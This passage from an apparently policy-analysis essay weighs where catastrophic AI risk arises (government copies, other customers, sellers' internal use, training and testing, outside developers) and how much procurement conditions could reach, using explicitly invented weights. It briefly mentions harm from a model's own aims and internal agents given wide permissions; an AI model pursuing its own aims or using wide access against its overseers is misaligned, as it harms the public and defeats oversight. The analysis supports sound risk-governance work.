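Delaney and colleagues write that internal models pose risks "distinct from, and sometimes greater than," those of publicly released models. Stix and colleagues made the more conditional claim in 2025 that risks from advanced internal systems could exceed those of earlier systems that companies had released. They were comparing future internal models with past public ones, so their claim doesn't imply that internal use makes up most of the risk at any one time.

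Developers often switch off safeguards for tests, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI also does so in training. An hour of testing or training may therefore be more dangerous than an hour of ordinary use. But the public uses these models far more, and some of those users want to do harm, so testing and training could still account for a smaller share of the total risk.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have argued that wide access can make AI safer. They wrote that a safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed," because more people can then help society prepare for disruption. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belt laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Their argument should be treated with caution because OpenAI earns its money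 by releasing models. It is still somewhat persuasive about concentrated power, one of the dangers of keeping a model in-house, but much less so about a model that helps with pathogens.

In the first version of the *AI Risk Repository* (2024), Peter Slattery and colleagues classified the risks described in dozens of published frameworks and found that about 65 percent concerned AI after deployment and 10 percent concerned AI before it. These are shares of written descriptions, many about problems such as bias and privacy, so they show what writers worried about more than where catastrophes are likely. Use inside a company can also count as deployment, so the 65 percent may not all concern released systems.

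Expert surveys estimate the probability of AI risks, but their categories don't separate the risks that contract terms reach from those they don't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm through misuse, accidents or a model's own aims, an average 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A separate category covers people who deliberately use AI for weapons or cyberattacks. The experts put both categories above 10 percent even with practical safeguards in place.

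Neither figure can serve as a weight for internal or external risk. A customer who uses a model to design a weapon belongs in the same category as an employee who does the same, although a purchase condition might reach only the customer. The categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. The survey's examples of catastrophe, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, are also far larger than what SB 53 counts as catastrophic, which has a death threshold of 50.

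*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses a category closer to what is needed, "organizational risks", which the prompt defines to include accidents at developers, leaked or stolen models and suppressed safety concerns. But the answers come from language models trained on what people had already written, so they add little independent evidence. Asking human experts a similar question would be more useful, especially if they were asked to divide 100 points among the places where a catastrophe could start.

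### A formula with invented weights

Without such a survey, the clearest approach is to make the guesses explicit. Divide all the targeted risk among six places and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 100 percent. The untouched share is then:

untouched share = 1 − the sum of the weights of the places that the condition reaches

Both sets of weights below are invented. The first assumes that customers of released models account for the largest part of the risk. The second moves much of that weight to sellers' internal use, training and testing, as a reader persuaded by Delaney and colleagues might do.

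| Where the risk arises | First weights | Second weights | Conditions that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies used by the government | 5% | 3% | Delivery, model, firm-wide |
| Other customers of the same models | 35% | 17% | Model, firm-wide |
| Sellers' internal use | 25% | 35% | Firm-wide |
| Sellers' training and testing | 15% | 25% | Firm-wide |
| Domestic developers that don't sell to the government | 5% | 5% | None |
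| Foreign developers | 15% | 15% | None |

With the first weights, a delivery condition reaches 5 percent of the risk and leaves 95 percent untouched. A model condition also reaches the 35 percent that comes from other customers, so it leaves 60 percent. A firm-wide condition reaches everything the sellers do and leaves 20 percent.

With the second weights, a delivery condition leaves 97 percent of the risk untouched and a model condition leaves 80 percent. The firm-wide figure stays at 20 percent because the weight moved from one part of the sellers' activity to another. It would change only if developers outside the government's contracts accounted for more or less of the risk. If Chinese companies caught up, and the weight on foreign developers doubled to 30 percent while the sellers' weight fell by 15 points, a firm-wide condition would leave 35 percent untouched.

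The figure for a delivery condition depends least on these guesses, because it would change much only if the government's own copies were given a very large weight. It is also the most relevant to current policy. The GSA and Energy clauses have no known term on catastrophic risk, so they probably leave more than 95 percent of the risk untouched under either set of weights.

### Reaching a risk is not the same as reducing it

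If a firm-wide condition reached 80 percent of the risk and halved that portion, most of the original risk would still remain. The remaining 60 percent would consist of the 40 percent that the condition reached but did not remove and the 20 percent that it did not reach.

It is also optimistic to assume that the condition halves the risk everywhere, because officials can check a public model more easily than a research cluster. If the condition halves the risk from copies held by customers, including the government, but cuts the risk from internal use, training and testing by only a fifth, 72 percent of the risk remains with the first weights and 78 percent with the second. The firm-wide result now depends on how the risk divides within the sellers.

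A narrow condition can do more than a broad one if officials enforce it better. For example, a model condition that removed 80 percent of the risk it reaches would leave 68 percent of the total risk under the first weights and 84 percent under the second. A firm-wide condition that removed 30 percent of the risk it reaches would leave 76 percent under either. To choose between them, an official would need to judge where the risk arises as well as how well each condition could be enforced.

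The six places are less separate than the formula assumes. A required test before release might catch a dangerous habit learned in training, so a model condition partly reaches the risk from training. If such tests could address a third of the 15 percent of risk assigned to training in the first set of weights, a model condition would leave 55 percent untouched instead of 60. Theft causes a similar problem, since a thief might take a checkpoint during training and use it long afterward. It seems best to assign that risk to training, because the developer could have prevented the theft then.

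A condition can also shift risk. A developer that finds a federal test too demanding might delay a release and keep using the model in-house, which helps prevent public misuse but may mean more agents with wide permissions inside the company. If that shifted 10 points of risk from customers to internal use, the first set's model condition would leave 70 percent of the risk untouched. Total risk could still fall if the delay reduced the risk of public misuse by more than it raised the risk from internal use. The formula can't show whether it would, because it measures only how the risk is divided.
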